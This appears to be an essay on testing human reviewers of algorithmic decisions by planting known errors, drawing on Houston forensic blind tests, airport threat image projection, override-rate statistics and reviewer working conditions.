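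A national service could still gather enough cases quickly. The Police National Database handles 25,000 face searches a month, so planting an extra 5 percent would add 1,250. If half of these contained only strangers, there would be about 200 planted errors a month for each of three ethnic groups. An operator who runs 100 searches a month would see only two or three planted errors monthly and would need more than six years to reach 200. To assess individuals, an employer would have to give them a separate face matching test.

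### Blind tests in a Houston crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center has planted test cases in its analysts' work since 2015. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the center as one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report the results through 2018 in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. The laboratory's director is a co-author, so this is not an outside evaluation.

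A separate quality division prepares the test cases, which include blood with a known alcohol content, drugs that police were going to destroy, and fingerprints from staff volunteers. It submits most of them through the police property room under the names of real officers who have agreed to this. The division tells each officer about the test so that they don't give it away if an analyst rings.

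The division submitted 973 test cases, of which analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. They recognised 31 of 284 drug cases but only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons. Some tests were recognisable because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with their other hand. Another included a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess, then uses their reasons to make the tests harder to recognise.

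The disguise matters because people may take more care when they know someone is testing them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms*, an article about the same Houston programme, cites complaints that declared tests are too easy.

The laboratory rated all 901 completed cases as satisfactory. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate of unsatisfactory work could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The standard for "satisfactory" was also sometimes low. A fingerprint comparison passed if the database search failed to list the volunteer, which left the examiner with no match to find. Only six fingerprint cases went on to a full confirmation. All six were correct, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be almost 40 percent. The volunteers' prints were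 also in the database under aliases, so the programme did not test the most dangerous situation in a face search, when the right person is absent and every candidate is wrong.

Testers can also be wrong about the correct answer. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated the sample. In a face search test, the equivalent would be a volunteer who is assumed to be absent from the database but has a forgotten custody photograph in it.

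The laboratory also had second examiners judge firearms evidence without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The two examiners disagreed in eight of 40 cases. They settled all eight by discussion, which does not show who was right. But a second examiner who had seen the first conclusion might never have raised the disagreement.

In 2018, supplies for these tests cost about $29,000 for blood and $20 for fingerprints. Staff time is the larger obstacle. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time employees to plant test cases amounting to about 5 percent of the monthly workload. A face search test would need few supplies, so most of its cost would also be staff time.

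### Planted threats in airport X-rays

Airports plant errors on a much larger scale. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they spotted it. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee algorithms, because reviewers who rarely see an error become less vigilant.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of the planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

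The researchers also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners considered 34 percent unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65 percent when the software placed the threat on loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it placed the threat in a bag.

If screeners had detected every unrealistic threat, they would have detected only about 82 percent of the realistic ones ((88 − 34) / 66 ≈ 0.82) and missed about 18 percent, instead of 12. That assumption is extreme, but Riz à Porta and colleagues agree that the detection rate probably overstates screeners' performance. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, since those who detect more planted threats also do better in a certification test.

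Planting threats to test screeners also changes how they perform. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so making threats more common helps screeners find them. If false matches are rare in a reviewer's ordinary work, planting many of them could make the reviewer more alert. If the organisation stops planting errors after a good result, its reviewers may not stay as careful.

### Why the override rate proves little alone

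Many organisations already know how often their reviewers override the algorithm, because counting overrides does not require knowing the right answers. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 of the algorithm's proposals, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | 20 (2%) | 20 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 20 (2%) | 0 | 40 |

Reviewer B misses all 20 errors and adds 20 more, but has the same override rate as Reviewer A, who is perfect.

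An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, according to the EDPS. Their review could have been perfect if the system was wrong in the other 5 percent. A perfect operator would have rejected fewer than one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts in 2024–25, based on POST's figures.

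The override rate becomes more useful when an organisation also knows the algorithm's error rate. If the algorithm is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers override a share *o*, and *o* is smaller than *e*, then

reviewer miss rate ≥ 1 − *o*/*e*

If VioGén were wrong in 20 percent of cases, officers who overrode it in 5 percent would miss at least three quarters of its errors. A high override rate would not show that officers were correcting errors, since every override could be a mistake.

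### Working conditions for reviewers

The EDPS says reviewers need several things to do their job well, including enough time, expertise, a clear interface, the authority to object and "fitting intentions". The evidence is better for some of these than for others.

People who have to decide very quickly tend to follow the algorithm, according to Barot. But extra time may not help people who lack the ability. In the passport experiments, untrained people did no better without a time limit than with one.

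**Authority.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. This case does not show how many errors the advisers would otherwise have corrected. An organisation could help measure this by planting errors and counting how often reviewers notice one but let it stand.

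**Intentions.** The EDPS cites a study in which the JRC, the European Commission's research service, studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt employees processed debts without proper review because management set targets for the number of debt notices. Asking such employees to be more careful would achieve little unless management also changed the targets.

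Forensic face examiners catch more false matches than untrained people, but bad advice can still mislead experts. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. Barot describes a study in which doctors with more expertise rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but bad advice still made their diagnoses worse. According to research that the EDPS cites, training that exposes people to a system's failures can reduce automation bias. The planted errors that reviewers missed would be good examples to use in this training.

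Testers should use the same screens that reviewers use at work, and repeat the test when the design changes, because even a display that is easy to understand can mislead. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

### Acting on the results

The remedy depends on where the misses occur. If a few operators account for most of them, the organisation can retrain or reassign those operators. If nearly everyone accepts the same look-alikes, more training may not help much, but a higher threshold would keep some of those faces off the list. If operators reject strangers at first but change their minds after seeing the score, the organisation could hide the score or record their first judgement.

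The Houston laboratory changed its procedures after individual tests. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination. The laboratory then had the technicians who deliver the evidence check the box too, rather than simply telling the supervisor and analyst to be more careful.

An organisation can also learn from real cases by checking a random sample of completed decisions. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the findings to improve the system and the training. It warns that these checks come too late for anyone a decision has already harmed, and do not help people whose cases are not sampled.

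Developers should correct the software using only errors confirmed by independent evidence. If they treated every override as correct, they would train the software to repeat Reviewer B's 20 mistakes.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial to test whether people decide better with the algorithm than without it, which planted errors do not show. Some reviewers always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead switch the algorithm on and off from one case to the next for the same reviewer. This can bias the result, because using the algorithm may change how people work when they don't have it.

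Before testing its reviewers, an organisation should decide which results would make it withdraw the tool. Suppose it wants reviewers to miss no more than 10 percent of errors in any group, and it plants 200 errors for each group. It could withdraw the tool only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for a group is above 10 percent, which takes at least 29 misses. Or it could keep the tool only if the whole interval for every group is below 10 percent, which allows at most 11 misses in each. If the highest number of misses in any group is between 12 and 28, the organisation would keep the tool under the first rule and withdraw it under the second.

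If reviewers fail a test only when the confidence interval for their miss rate lies entirely above the limit, they will usually pass a small test, because its interval is wide. An organisation that presents its reviewers as the safeguard against a known bias, as the Home Office does, should have to show that their miss rate is below the limit.
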